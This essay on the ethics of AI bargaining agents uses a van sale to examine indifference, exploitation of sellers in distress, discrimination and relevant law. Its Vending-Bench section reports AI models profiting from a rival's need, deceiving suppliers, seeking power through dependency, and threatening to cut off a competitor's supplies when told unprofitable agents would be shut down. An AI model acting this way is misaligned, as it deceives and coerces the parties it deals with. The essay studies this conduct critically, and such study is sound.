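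Derek Parfit's example of a gangster shows a limit to this account. The gangster regards a barista as a mere tool and would treat her however served him best. He pays for his coffee because paying happens to serve him best. His attitude is appalling, but he does nothing wrong in buying the coffee. By the same reasoning, an indifferent van buyer does nothing wrong in an ordinary sale.

That defence is less convincing for the provider of an AI agent. The gangster might never meet a barista he would gain by mistreating, but a provider whose agents handle a hundred thousand sales can be nearly certain that some sellers will be in distress. If it supplies an indifferent agent, it has decided in advance how the agent will treat them.

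### A formula for the three dispositions

A designer cannot program "do not be indifferent" as it stands, but a simple formula captures most of what the distinction requires. Let the agent maximise

(principal's gain) + λ × (counterparty's gain),

where λ (lambda) is the weight it gives to the counterparty. An *indifferent* agent has λ = 0 whatever it learns. An *altruistic* agent has a constant λ above zero. A *conditional* agent, which ignores the counterparty's ends without being indifferent to them, has λ = 0 unless a trigger condition holds, and a positive λ when one does. A malicious agent would have a negative λ. Any agent with λ below 1 is partial to its principal, including an altruistic one.

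To see how these agents behave, suppose each makes the van seller a single final offer. The seller might refuse a price only slightly better than her outside option, out of pride or in the hope of another buyer. So let the chance that she accepts rise evenly from zero at her outside option to certainty at £9,000. Write S for the surplus and x for how far the offer exceeds her outside option. Her chance of accepting is then x/S, and the agent maximises

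(x/S) × [(S − x) + λx].

For any λ from 0 to ½, the best choice is x = S / (2(1 − λ)). The agent offers her half the surplus when λ = 0, which is again the midpoint price, and two-thirds of the surplus when λ = ¼.

| Agent | Value of λ | Offer, ordinary version | Offer, distress version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 | £7,500 | £6,000 |
| Altruistic | ¼ | £8,000 | £7,000 |
| Conditional | 0, or ¼ if she is in distress | £7,500 | £7,000 |

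The indifferent and conditional agents make the same offer in the ordinary version, as they would in any sale without a trigger, so random testing may fail to tell them apart. If one seller in a hundred is in distress, there is a 37% chance that a hundred randomly chosen test sales will include no such seller. With three hundred sales, the chance is still about 5%.

A tester has to create the trigger cases deliberately, for example by running the same negotiation with and without a message about eviction, and could still misread the result. When the seller is in distress, the conditional agent lowers its offer from £7,500 to £7,000 because her outside option is worse. It still treats her better than the indifferent agent would, but a tester who expected a higher offer than in the ordinary sale would fail both agents.

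Indifference is in one respect easier to judge in software than in people. Formosa and Sticker warn against inferring indifference from a single failure to help, since the person who walks past may be a committed humanitarian taking her first day off in years. An AI agent doesn't need rest, and a tester can run the same case fifty times to see whether it repeatedly fails to help.

A principal might also accept a conditional agent more readily than an altruistic one because it would cost less. In the distress version, moving λ from 0 to ¼ lowers the buyer's expected gain by about £167 and raises the seller's by about £1,167, allowing for the chance that she refuses. In the ordinary version, the same change costs the buyer about £83. Over a hundred sales, one of them to a seller in distress, an altruistic agent would cost its principals roughly £8,400 more than an indifferent one, while a conditional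 agent would cost them £167 more.

One weakness of the formula is that it moves the price here only because the agent is unsure whether the seller will accept. If they knew the lowest price she would take, all agents with λ below 1, including the altruistic one, would push her down to £3,000. Each pound off the price would add £1 to the buyer's side of the sum and subtract only λ from the seller's. To prevent this, the agent has to count how much the money matters to her, not just the number of pounds. Suppose she needs £6,500 to keep her home, and each pound up to that sum matters five times as much to her as a pound does to the buyer. With λ = ¼, each of those pounds counts for 1.25 on her side against 1 on his, so the agent offers £6,500 and no more.

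### Can software be indifferent?

An AI agent can be indifferent in the sense used here even if it has no attitudes, because the definition concerns the agent's policy, meaning what it would do if the facts were different. This definition also has support in the philosophical literature. Stohr holds that indifference need not involve apathy, and Lillehammer's *Minding Your Own Business* describes indifference as a disinterested state or disposition of "someone or something". Kant's test applies to maxims, the principles on which people act, and a policy is the nearest thing a program has to a maxim.

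Kant's example of the cold-hearted benefactor, who is unmoved by other people's suffering but helps them because it is his duty, suggests that feelings are not essential. Stohr warns that this man may come to despise the people he helps for being weaker than he is, or may start to enjoy feeling superior to them. A conditional agent without attitudes would presumably avoid both dangers, but it cannot be blamed if its policy is indifferent. The people who wrote the policy, or who chose it knowing what it would do, may deserve criticism instead.

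### When indifference is appropriate

Some indifference is a good thing. Lillehammer describes four kinds that can be virtuous:

- *Virtuous apathy* is simply taking no interest, as with the fiftieth message in a spam folder.
- *Virtuous rejection* involves judging that something does not deserve concern.
- *Controlled indifference* serves some other purpose, as when a footballer ignores the opposing fans' hateful songs so that he can score a penalty.
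- *Indifference as civility* includes leaving a co-author to decide for himself where he does his writing.

An agent needs some kinds of indifference. It could not function if it treated every remark in a seller's listing as a possible request for help. Formosa and Sticker mention Kant's criticism of "fantastically virtuous" people, who turn virtue into a kind of tyranny by thinking duty is at stake in every decision. It may also be good for an agent not to care what the seller's religion is or whether she will spend the money sensibly. Lillehammer similarly notes that public institutions can prevent discrimination by disregarding religious and ethical differences.

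These examples do not show that it is acceptable to be indifferent to a *person's ends*. Most of them concern a particular thing, such as a song or a message, and the person who disregards it may care deeply about other things. Lillehammer also says that controlled indifference can depend on whether the thing disregarded is small relative to the goal. If the footballer would stop on seeing a fan collapse, then in the terms used here he is ignoring the crowd but is not indifferent to it. Likewise, an agent can disregard a seller's ethnicity when it sets a price and still respond to the fact that dealers have turned her away because of it.

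### Agents that avoid finding out

A conditional agent helps only if it notices that a trigger condition holds, and its principal does better on average when it doesn't help. An agent trained only on the prices it obtains might therefore learn not to ask why a seller is in a hurry, or to change the subject when she starts to explain, even if no one intended this. Its rules would still contain a trigger, but in practice it would behave like an indifferent agent.

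In people this is called *wilful blindness*. Someone avoids confirming what he already suspects so that he can say he didn't know. Stohr describes something close to it in her account of self-deception, using a scene from Jane Austen's *Sense and Sensibility*. John Dashwood, who has promised his father to look after his three half-sisters, plans to give them £1,000 each. His wife Fanny talks him down to £500 each, then a small annuity, then an occasional present of £50, and finally some help with moving house. By the end he thinks giving them more might be improper. He never decides to break his promise, but at each step he finds a reason to think it requires less than he thought before.

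Stohr adds that a community can make this easier, because when everyone around us ignores a certain kind of need, it is harder to see that we are failing to respond to it. The same could happen among providers of bargaining agents. If every other agent on a marketplace avoided asking sellers about their circumstances, a provider whose agent did ask might look intrusive.

An agent need not investigate everyone it deals with, any more than a human buyer must, but it must not avoid evidence that comes its way. The trigger should depend on what it would be reasonable to believe given everything the agent has seen, and not on whether the seller has stated her need outright. The encyclopedia describes a similar standard for consent, on which what matters is whether the user could reasonably believe that the other person had agreed. An agent that has read "must go by Thursday, bailiffs coming" then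 has reason to think the seller is in distress, even if it never asked. (Sellers could write such things falsely, which is a reason to require more than a bare claim when the stakes are high.)

### The same facts can help or harm

An agent that looks for signs of need also collects the information it would use to exploit that need. In the van example, suppose the seller is in distress and the buyer's agent is indifferent to her ends. If the agent doesn't know about her distress, it assumes she could go to the dealer and offers £7,500. If it finds out about the pawnbroker, it offers £6,000, which leaves her £1,500 worse off.

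More surprisingly, she is also better off with the uninformed agent than with the conditional one. When the conditional agent learns of her distress, it starts to give weight to her gain, but it also lowers its estimate of what she will accept. At λ = ¼ the second effect is larger, so she gets £7,000 instead of £7,500. The two effects cancel out only at λ = ⅓. A provider could therefore truthfully advertise an agent that "takes account of sellers in difficulty", even though those sellers would have done better if the agent had not known about their difficulty.

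A designer could respond by separating the two uses of the information. One component would look for signs of distress and could raise an offer but never lower it. Another would set the price without access to the first one's findings. This is hard to build, because the same message may reveal both that the seller is desperate and that the van has a slipping clutch, and a language model that has read it cannot easily disregard the desperation when setting a price. The provider could at least compare what the agent offers a seller who mentions the bailiffs with what it offers an otherwise identical seller who doesn't. If the first seller gets less, the agent is using her distress against her, whatever weight its formula gives to her gain.

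## Bargaining with someone in distress

Suppose the buyer's agent learns from the van seller's messages that she must have cash within two days and that her only other offer is the pawnbroker's £3,000. The agent offers £3,200 and she accepts. She ends up £200 better off than if she had sold to the pawnbroker, while the buyer gains £5,800, about 97% of the surplus. The agent told no lies and made no threats, but many people would still think the buyer had taken advantage of her.

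Distress here means an urgent need with few ways of meeting it, and it often impairs judgement as well. Poor judgement can make the seller's position worse, since someone who hasn't slept since the bailiffs' letter came may take £3,200 without ringing a second dealer. An agent can help without giving up much by leaving its offer open overnight and suggesting that the seller ask around. But extra time doesn't help someone who has already asked everyone, and a person in distress may be thinking clearly. For example, the captain of a sinking ship who agrees to a ruinous price for a tow has probably made the best decision he could.

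*Exploitation* means taking unfair advantage of someone. It often leaves the victim worse off, as when a landlord bullies a tenant out of her deposit. But the van seller agrees to the £3,200 sale and benefits from it, so if the buyer exploits her, the unfairness must lie in something other than harm or force. Vrousalis (2017), in *Exploitation*, sorts theories of what makes exploitation unfair into three families. The first starts from people's welfare and looks at harm or mutual benefit. The second starts from respect and includes accounts based on fairness, rights and treating people as mere means. The third starts from freedom, and on these theories the wrong lies in one person being vulnerable to another or dominated by them.

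### What price would the buyer have to pay?

The best-known fairness account is in the philosopher Alan Wertheimer's book *Exploitation* (1996). He compared the actual price with the one that informed buyers and sellers, none of them under special pressure, would reach in a competitive market. On this account, a buyer who uses a seller's emergency to pay less than that takes unfair advantage of her. Her emergency doesn't affect the comparison price, because in a competitive market other buyers would outbid anyone who tried to profit from it.

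This price is harder to estimate than it looks, because it depends on how many buyers and sellers there are in the wider trade. Ten buyers like this one competing for a single van would bid the price up to £9,000, while ten sellers of such vans competing for one buyer would undercut each other until it fell to the dealer's £6,000. A reasonable guess is £7,500, the midpoint in the ordinary version.

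Wertheimer's standard also gives an odd result when the buyer wants the van less. Someone who values it at only £5,000 cannot pay £7,500 without ending up worse off. If he pays £4,900, he gains £100 and the seller gains £1,900. The standard implies that he has exploited her, because he paid £2,600 less than the competitive price, but that is hard to believe.

Mikhail Valdman's *A Theory of Wrongful Exploitation* (2009) avoids this problem by looking at what the stronger party gains from the deal. In his main example, a hiker with a snakebite will die without an antidote, and a passer-by asks $20,000 for one that shops sell for $10. Valdman argues that people have a duty not to extract excessive benefits from someone who cannot, or cannot reasonably, refuse their offer. A collector who pays $20,000 for a stamp has no such complaint, however little it cost the dealer, because he can live without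 the stamp.

The van seller cannot reasonably refuse £3,200 if her home is at stake and nobody else will pay as much. One benchmark for an excessive benefit is the most the buyer could have gained from a seller able to refuse, who would have gone to the dealer rather than take less than £6,000. Another is what he would probably have gained from such a seller, which is £1,500 at a price of £7,500. Under Valdman's duty, he must therefore pay at least £6,000 and perhaps as much as £7,500. The man who values the van at £5,000 does nothing wrong, because his gain of £100 is not excessive.

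In *Needs Exploitation* (2008), Jeremy Snyder argued that the general duty to help others becomes more specific when someone depends on you, as workers depend on an employer. The employer must give up as much of his gain as he reasonably can until his workers reach a decent minimum. Suppose the van seller needs £6,500 to be sure of keeping her home, and must borrow any shortfall. If this duty applies to her, it sets the price at £6,500 and no higher. But Snyder developed it with lasting relationships in mind, and a buyer who will never see the seller again may owe her less than an employer owes his staff.

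| Standard | Price | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the actual sale) | £3,200 | £200 | £5,800 |
| Wertheimer: competitive price | about £7,500 | £4,500 | £1,500 |
| Valdman: no excessive benefit | £6,000 to £7,500 | £3,000 to £4,500 | £3,000 to £1,500 |
| Snyder: her basic need | £6,500 | £3,500 | £2,500 |

All three philosophers would condemn the £3,200 sale by a wide margin, so a designer can forbid it without choosing between them. They disagree about prices from £6,000 to £7,500. The even-handed midpoint in the distress version is £6,000, which satisfies the weaker reading of Valdman's duty but leaves the seller £500 short of what she needs. Making up that £500 would reduce the buyer's gain from £3,000 to £2,500.

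On theories that start from freedom, a better price may not remove the whole wrong. If the wrong is that the buyer has power over the seller and uses it for his own gain, he still has that power when he pays £6,500. Awan takes a related approach in a University of Washington doctoral dissertation. He finds that the leading theories cannot handle all the problems in the literature, and treats exploitation as wrongfully taking advantage of an unequal relationship. The point applies most strongly to landlords and employers, who can make another demand next month. In a single sale, the buyer's power ends when he drives away, so the price matters more.

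### Can a deal be worse than no deal?

The buyer's obvious defence is that he didn't have to buy the van. If he had stayed at home, the seller would have been £200 worse off and nobody would have blamed him.

Behind this defence lies the *non-worseness claim*, which Wertheimer named but did not accept. It holds that a voluntary deal that benefits both sides cannot be morally worse than no deal. Berkey (2016), in *Who is Wronged by Wrongful Exploitation*, notes that some versions add a further condition, that the deal must harm no third party. With that included, the buyer's argument runs:

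1. The buyer may refuse to buy the van.
2. The sale at £3,200 is voluntary, and it leaves both parties better off than if he had refused.
3. It harms nobody else.
4. So it cannot be morally worse than refusing.
5. Since he may refuse, he may also buy at £3,200.

The philosopher Matt Zwolinski used this reasoning in *The Ethics of Price Gouging* (2008) to defend sellers who raise their prices steeply after a disaster. Someone who drives a lorryload of generators into a flooded town and charges double does more for the residents than the millions who stay at home, but only the driver gets the blame. Zwolinski also argued that high prices discourage people from buying more than they need, which leaves some for others, and that the prospect of a profit brings in supplies that would not otherwise arrive.

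Snyder replied that high prices also affect who goes without, and that the poorest may be unable to buy essentials at all. Limiting each customer to one generator would share out the stock without pricing anyone out, though it would do less to attract more supplies than high prices would.

In the van sale, the buyer rather than the seller profits from the emergency, but the argument about supply still applies. If buyers can make £5,800 from desperate sellers, more buyers will look for such sellers, and competition should then push the price up. This is a good reason not to ban firms that buy vans for quick cash. It is a weaker defence of a buyer whose agent has found a seller nobody else is bidding for, especially since searching listings costs the agent almost nothing and even a small profit would justify the search.

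Critics can reject the first step of the argument. If a person's need is grave enough, others may have a duty to help her. Refusing to deal with her would then be wrong, and a poor offer could not be defended as better than refusing. This seems right about the passer-by with the antidote, who may not simply walk on. It is less convincing about the van, because few people think a buyer must choose whichever seller is in the most trouble.

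If the buyer may refuse, but buying at £3,200 is wrong, it seems that he should refuse, which would leave the seller worse off. Horton (2019), in *The Exploitation Problem*, presents this as a general difficulty for anyone who thinks exploitation is wrong even when the victim consents, since it seems to follow that people should leave others to suffer rather than exploit them. Horton observes that this conclusion is hard to accept, but that avoiding it seems to require a view more demanding than most people find plausible.

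Another reply accepts that the buyer may refuse the deal but denies that this makes it permissible to pay £3,200, since whether an act is wrong can depend on the person's other options. In *Exploitation and Effective Altruism*, Muñoz compares exploitation to giving to a wasteful charity, which also seems wrong even though it does more good than giving nothing, which is permissible. Muñoz proposes a single answer to both puzzles, but Horton thinks there isn't one.

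An answer of this kind can appeal to *prerogatives*, the permissions people have to put their own lives and plans first. A prerogative might excuse someone for giving nothing to charity, but it would not excuse him for choosing the worse of two charities when both cost him the same. Similarly, the buyer's freedom to spend his money as he likes explains why he may refuse the van, but not why, once he has decided to buy it, he may keep £3,300 that the seller needs for her home.

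The comparison is imperfect, because switching charities costs the donor nothing, while paying £6,500 rather than £3,200 costs the buyer £3,300. The buyer could say he is entitled to that money, but his claim to keep all of it is fairly weak, because at least £2,800 of his £5,800 gain exists only because of the seller's emergency. Without the emergency, she would have gone to the dealer. People could still disagree about how much he should give up. The non-worseness claim is right that the sale helps her, but it doesn't justify the price, because the buyer could also have bought at a higher one.

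### Paying more, squeezing or walking away

An AI agent that has found the seller can pay her £6,500, press her to accept £3,200, or walk away. The ban on exploitation rules out the second option, but a careless designer could satisfy the ban by making the agent walk away. For example, an agent simply told never to exploit anyone might end the conversation whenever a seller mentioned bailiffs. The provider would avoid embarrassment, but the buyer would lose a van worth £9,000 to him, and the seller would have to go to the pawnbroker.

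Providers also choose a policy for thousands of sales, which changes the argument about non-worseness. Suppose a provider forbids its agents to pay a seller in distress less than £6,500. Some buyers will walk away because the van is not worth that much to them. But a seller gains £3,500 from a sale at this floor and only £200 from the squeeze, so sellers do better on average with the floor unless about 94% or more of buyers walk away.

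The few sellers whose buyers refused would still lose £200 each, and Zwolinski could fairly object on their behalf. To protect them, the provider could let an agent pay less than the floor when its principal values the van at less than that. The man who values it at £5,000 could then offer £4,900. But every buyer would have a reason to understate the van's value to his agent, so the provider might need to check such claims against what similar buyers pay. A floor also requires the agent to spend more of its principal's money, which raises the question of whether it may do so without asking him.

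### How the law treats rescues and hard bargains

Courts have long dealt with this problem at sea, where the parties often have to agree on a price while a ship is in danger.

In *Post v. Jones* (1856), the US Supreme Court ruled on the sale of oil from the whaling ship *Richmond*, which had run aground in the Arctic. Three other whalers arrived, and the *Richmond*'s captain agreed to auction the oil to them, for a dollar a barrel or less. The court refused to treat this as a genuine sale, because there had been "no market, no money, no competition" and the captain had no choice but to take what they offered. It treated the buyers as salvors instead, entitled to a fair reward for saving the oil but not to keep it at the auction price.

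An English court did much the same in *The Port Caledonia and The Anna* (1903). Two ships were sheltering from bad weather when one began to drag her anchor towards the other. A tug arrived, and its master refused to pass a rope for less than £1,000. The captain agreed. The court set the agreement aside and awarded the tug £200.

These cases avoid the choice between exploiting someone and abandoning her. The rescuer earns a reward, and the court makes it large enough that other ships will keep attempting rescues, which addresses much of Zwolinski's concern about incentives. Under the international salvage convention of 1989, which follows the same approach, a court can change or cancel a contract made under the influence of danger if its terms are inequitable. A salvor also takes risks and spends money on equipment, while the van buyer's agent has done neither and so has a weaker claim to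 a premium.

No equivalent rule covers sales on land. Lord Denning, an English judge, proposed in 1975 that courts should relieve people from unfair contracts made under unequal bargaining power, but the House of Lords rejected such a general principle in 1985. A seller who wanted to undo the £3,200 deal would have to rely on one of three narrower doctrines.

*Duress* requires illegitimate pressure that causes someone to agree when she has no reasonable alternative. The van seller had no reasonable alternative, but the agent only threatened not to buy, which it was entitled to do. In a 2021 case about an airline and a travel agency, the UK Supreme Court accepted that a lawful threat can sometimes amount to duress, but only in very narrow circumstances, so the seller would almost certainly lose a duress claim.

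*Undue influence* concerns the abuse of trust. A court can presume it when one person placed trust and confidence in another and then entered a deal that calls for an explanation, such as signing over a house to an adviser. Two strangers haggling over a van have no relationship of trust. An agent that spent an hour sympathising with the seller and advising her about the bailiffs before naming its price might create that trust, and its friendly manner would then count against the buyer.

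The doctrine of *unconscionability* fits this case best. English courts look for a serious disadvantage such as poverty or ignorance, morally culpable exploitation of it by the other side, and terms that are oppressive and not merely hard. American courts usually look for a lack of meaningful choice and terms unreasonably favourable to the other side. The seller has a reasonable case on the price and on her lack of choice. The English requirement of culpable conduct is harder to meet because the buyer may not have known about the bailiffs, although his agent did. If courts considered only what buyers personally knew, buyers could escape the doctrine by never reading their agents' messages.

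Even a successful claim might not help her much, because the normal remedy is to undo the sale, and she would have to return £3,200 that she had already paid to the bailiffs. (The EU's AI Act instead bans some AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities.) Private law probably catches at most the worst cases, and only when the victim can afford to sue, so it mostly leaves the price to whoever designs or instructs the agent.

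### How AI systems have treated parties in need

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, has produced a vivid example of an agent taking advantage of a party in need. In its simulation, Vending-Bench 2, a language model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, finding suppliers, negotiating by email and setting prices. In a version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can trade with one another.

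In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of about $8,017 over five runs, compared with $5,478 for the previous best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro. According to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), a summary of Andon Labs' post, the model was told to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance after one year.

In the Arena, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, trading under the name Owen Johnson, ran out of stock and asked Opus to sell it some, as a newsletter from Inc. recounts. Opus reasoned: "Owen needs stock badly. I can profit from this!" It sold the goods at markups of 22% to 75%, according to Claude World. (TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives a different version, in which Opus raised the price of its own Kit Kats by 75%. That would have affected its customers rather than its rival.)

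The markups alone do not show that the deal was exploitative. Suppose Opus could replace a chocolate bar for $1 and its rival could resell it for $2.50. At a 75% markup the rival pays $1.75, so each side gains 75 cents. The model's stated reasoning is more worrying than its prices, because the model treated the rival's need purely as an opportunity. To show that need raised the price, Andon Labs would have to compare the prices Opus charged when a rival's machine was empty and when it was full.

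The behaviour also may not fully carry over to a human seller, for two reasons. The rival was another program, with no home to lose, and Opus could tell that it was in a game. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly* reproduces a comment in which Anthropic's Sam Bowman acknowledged the second point. Bowman's summary was that if you ask the model to be ruthless, it might be. But a buyer who types "get me a van for as little as you can" is asking for something similar, probably without meaning to, and his agent will be dealing with a real person.

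Tests of newer models have had mixed results. According to a set of notes titled *Andon Labs*, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off its supplies unless the competitor charged the prices Mythos wanted. The test instructions included a threat to shut down all but the most profitable agents.

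Claude Opus 4.7 also behaved deceptively and sought power over its rivals. In *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reported neither behavior in Claude Opus 4.8. But Opus 4.8 was a worse trader. It accepted supplier prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 accepted and sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers. When it declined to act unethically, its reasoning seemed to reflect fear of punishment more than concern for anyone. Its better conduct is therefore weak evidence that it would avoid exploiting a seller in distress if it didn't expect to be punished.

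The improvement did not last. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described how Claude Fable 5 planned to profit from a competitor while "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". In September, the company tested Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, with six solo runs for each model and four games against one another. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) mainly reports that all three models deceived their suppliers. These findings are of little help in predicting how the models would treat a supplier who was desperate for a sale.

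*How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied real debt collection calls to consumers who had fallen behind on their loans, many of whom were presumably short of money. The study used a randomised experiment and a regression discontinuity, which compares people just on either side of a cut-off that affects how a firm treats them. AI callers were substantially less effective than human callers at getting borrowers to pay.

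When humans took over from the AI six days after the missed payment, they closed much of the gap, but not all of it. A year later, borrowers whom the AI had called first had repaid 1% less of the original late payment than those called only by humans, and they were more likely to miss later payments.

Choi and colleagues measured repayment, which cannot show whether AI callers are kinder. A caller can collect less because it shows more consideration or because people find it easier to ignore. The borrowers did not necessarily benefit either, since further missed payments can bring charges and damage a person's credit record. The paper dates from March 2025, so the results may understate how much pressure newer systems can apply. If borrowers were safer with those callers only because the callers were unpersuasive, that protection will disappear as the technology improves, unless lenders limit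 what an AI caller may say to someone who cannot pay.

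## Bargaining with someone who faces injustice

The injustice version of the van sale has the same £3,000 outside option and £6,000 midpoint as the distress version, but here the seller's outside option is low because local dealers refuse to deal with her due to her ethnicity. She has no emergency, so an agent that looks only for signs of distress will find none.

To separate injustice from need, suppose she is well off and could leave the van on her drive for a year. Valdman's duty not to take excessive benefits protects people who cannot reasonably refuse an offer, and she can refuse this one. Snyder's duty protects people below a decent minimum, and she is well above it. If she still has a complaint about £6,000, it must relate to why her other offers are so low.

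### Does it matter why her position is weak?

The philosopher Hillel Steiner's 1984 article, *A Liberal Theory of Exploitation*, compares the price someone gets with the price she would have got if nobody had violated anyone's rights beforehand. On his theory, if a violation lowered her price, the person who benefits exploits her, even though someone else committed the violation. Without the discrimination, a dealer would have offered the van seller £6,000 and the midpoint would have been £7,500, so a buyer who pays £6,000 exploits her by £1,500.

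This depends on whether the dealers violated one of her rights. A strict libertarian would say that dealers may refuse anyone they like, in which case nothing is wrong with the price by Steiner's comparison. Someone who thinks businesses owe every customer equal treatment would disagree. Steiner's theory also implies that a buyer in the distress version exploits nobody, however little he pays, unless some earlier injustice caused the seller's emergency.

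Many philosophers doubt that exploitation requires an injustice. In *Exploitation, Vulnerability, and Social Domination*, Vrousalis (2013) imagines a man stuck in a pit. A passer-by could easily get him out, but will do so only if he pays a million euros or signs a sweatshop contract. Vrousalis thinks the passer-by exploits the man even if no one has treated him unjustly, for example if he turned down cheap insurance against falling into pits. Valdman's *Exploitation and injustice* goes further, arguing that whether one person wrongly exploits another is "wholly unrelated" to whether he takes advantage of an injustice against her.

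Vrousalis treats exploitation as a kind of domination. Someone exploits another person when, within a systematic relationship, he uses her vulnerability to extract a net benefit. The power he uses may depend on other people. In another of Vrousalis's examples, three thugs surround a man whom none of them could beat alone. One demands the man's money, takes it and runs off without sharing it. That thug dominates the victim, even though he needed the other two to do so.

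The van buyer also profits from what other people do to the seller. But the thugs are a gang, and Vrousalis's definition covers the power of a group to which the dominator belongs. A buyer with no connection to the dealers doesn't clearly fit that definition. One of the dealers would fit it better if he offered the seller £3,000 because he knew that the others would turn her away.

The pit example counts against Steiner because it shows that exploitation can occur without injustice, but it leaves open whether injustice makes a difference when it is present. The philosopher Erik Malmqvist, who wrote *Taking Advantage of Injustice* (2013), has defended the view that it can. In later work on drug trials that companies move to poor countries, he argued that a voluntary deal can be worse than neglect when it takes advantage of unjust background conditions, even if both sides gain.

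One reason to agree is that discrimination repeatedly affects the same people. Anyone might need cash in a hurry, and someone who sells cheaply in an emergency this year may buy cheaply from someone else next year. But a seller whom dealers refuse because of her ethnicity will probably be refused again when she sells her next van. If every buyer offers her less because she has few other options, she loses money on each sale, with no later gains to offset the losses. This gives her grounds for complaint even if she is well off.

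The van buyer could take advantage of the seller without meaning to. Steiner (*Exploitation, Intentionality and Injustice*, 2017) argues that exploitative acts need not be intentional, insofar as exploitation is a form of injustice. Vrousalis agrees, and describes a poor man who must sell his expensive coat to buy food. A buyer mistakes him for an eccentric millionaire and offers very little, and his hunger makes him accept. If they are right, the van buyer can exploit the seller through an agent that has no intentions at all, even if he never learns about the dealers. She would still have a complaint about the price, though he would deserve little blame.

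### The buyer who did nothing wrong

The buyer can defend a price of £6,000 as follows:

1. He took no part in the discrimination.
2. Someone who took no part in a wrong owes its victim no more than he owes anyone else.
3. Buying at £6,000 leaves the seller better off than refusing to trade.
4. So he may buy at £6,000.

The first premise is true, and some economists would add that the buyer is helping to end the discrimination. Gary Becker argued in the 1950s that businesses that discriminate lose profitable deals to buyers who will trade with anyone. But as with sellers in distress, competition raises the price only when several such buyers are bidding, and this seller has found only one.

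The second premise is more doubtful. It seems right about a glazier who mends a window after a racist attack. He earns money because of the attack, but he charges the householder what he charges everyone else, and nobody thinks he owes her a discount. The van buyer, however, pays this seller £1,500 less than he would pay another seller for the same van. He is closer to someone who buys a bicycle in good faith and then learns that it was stolen. That person did nothing wrong either, but English law will usually make him give it back. The van seller's claim is weaker than that of the bicycle's owner, because she never had the £1,500, but the buyer's innocence doesn't defeat it.

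The third premise is true, but it has the same weakness as the non-worseness claim in the distress version. It compares buying at £6,000 only with not buying, although the buyer could also pay £7,500.

### Should the seller turn down an insulting offer?

The seller might refuse a low offer even though accepting would leave her richer. *Dignity and the Value of Rejecting Profitable but Insulting Offers* (Athanasiou, London and Zollman, 2015) describes a plumber who normally charges $50 an hour. He has no work today and hates being idle. His wealthy neighbour knows this and offers him $6 an hour to move a sink. The plumber is privately willing to accept $25, but he finds $6 demeaning, so he refuses and watches television instead.

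The paper models the choice with the *ultimatum game*, in which one person proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or refuses. If she refuses, neither gets anything. A responder the paper calls Hobbesian accepts any gain. A Kantian refuses anything below a threshold because she thinks a smaller share fails to respect her as an equal, not because she would trade her dignity for enough money. Once an offer meets the threshold, she cares only about the money.

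Treat the surplus as 1, let r be the Kantian's threshold, and let a be the proportion of responders who are Kantian. A proposer who can't tell the two types apart has two sensible options:

- Offer r, which everyone accepts, and keep 1 − r.
- Offer next to nothing, which only the Hobbesians accept, and keep about 1 − a on average.

If some sellers insist on a minimum share of the surplus, offering that share to everyone pays at least as well as offering everyone almost nothing, provided the fraction of sellers who insist is at least as large as the share. In the van sale, suppose some sellers refuse any price below £4,500, which would give them a quarter of the £6,000 surplus. If at least a quarter of sellers are like this, a self-interested agent that makes one final offer will offer £4,500 to everyone, including sellers who would have taken £3,001.

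So a seller who turns down £4,000 gives up £1,000, but if enough sellers do the same, they raise the offers that others receive. Asking this of someone facing eviction would be harsh. Athanasiou and colleagues doubt that a Kantian should accept an insulting offer even in dire need, though their model can allow for such need by counting only the Kantians who can afford to refuse. The well-off seller in the injustice version can afford to refuse, and she has more reason than the plumber to feel insulted. A buyer who knows why the dealers turned her away and offers £3,100 is trying to profit from their prejudice.

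An agent that could tell the two types apart would undo this protection, since it could offer £4,500 to proud sellers and £3,001 to the others. The paper also argues that even a community of Hobbesians would have reason to write the Kantian standard into law. A legal minimum, or one that a provider builds into its agents, protects sellers who can't afford to refuse, even when the agent can tell the two types apart.

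### How people and AI systems treat different groups

The best-known evidence of discrimination in bargaining comes from car dealerships in the Chicago area. *Race and Gender Discrimination in Bargaining for a New Car* (Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman, 1995) reports a study in which pairs of trained testers negotiated for the same model at the same dealership. One tester in each pair was a white man, and the other was a white woman, a Black woman or a Black man of similar age and education. Both followed the same script.

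Across more than 300 of these paired visits, dealers' final offers were higher than those to white men by about $1,100 for Black men, $410 for Black women and $92 for white women. Dealers may have guessed from customers' appearance how much they would pay, although the data did not clearly favour any single explanation. If they did, they were doing crudely what a bargaining agent does when it estimates a reservation price.

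Language models have shown similar disparities when they give advice. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2024) asked several models for help in situations such as buying a bicycle, a car or a house from a named person, changing only the name. The study put each of 42 questions to its main model, a version of GPT-4, 100 times for each of 40 names. The models tended to suggest lower opening offers when the seller had a name common among Black people or women. Across all the scenarios, names common among Black women produced the worst results. Adding descriptive detail, such as the car's make and year, sometimes widened the gap, but adding a number that bore directly on the answer, such as the car's estimated value, removed it in most cases.

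Those models are now old, but a newer study, *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026), also found large gaps. It asked four models to advise job candidates who differed only in name and pronouns, and all four suggested higher salary targets for men. The difference ranged from $1,594 for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to $15,915 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in between.

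The models also ranked 25 terms that a candidate might negotiate. They gave remote work and parental leave higher priority for women, and company shares and relocation help higher priority for men, although the candidates had said nothing about their families or what they wanted. An agent that bargained on this basis might win a woman remote work she never asked for and fail to ask for shares. Her own agent would then be treating her unequally, so she could lose out even if the employer treated everyone alike.

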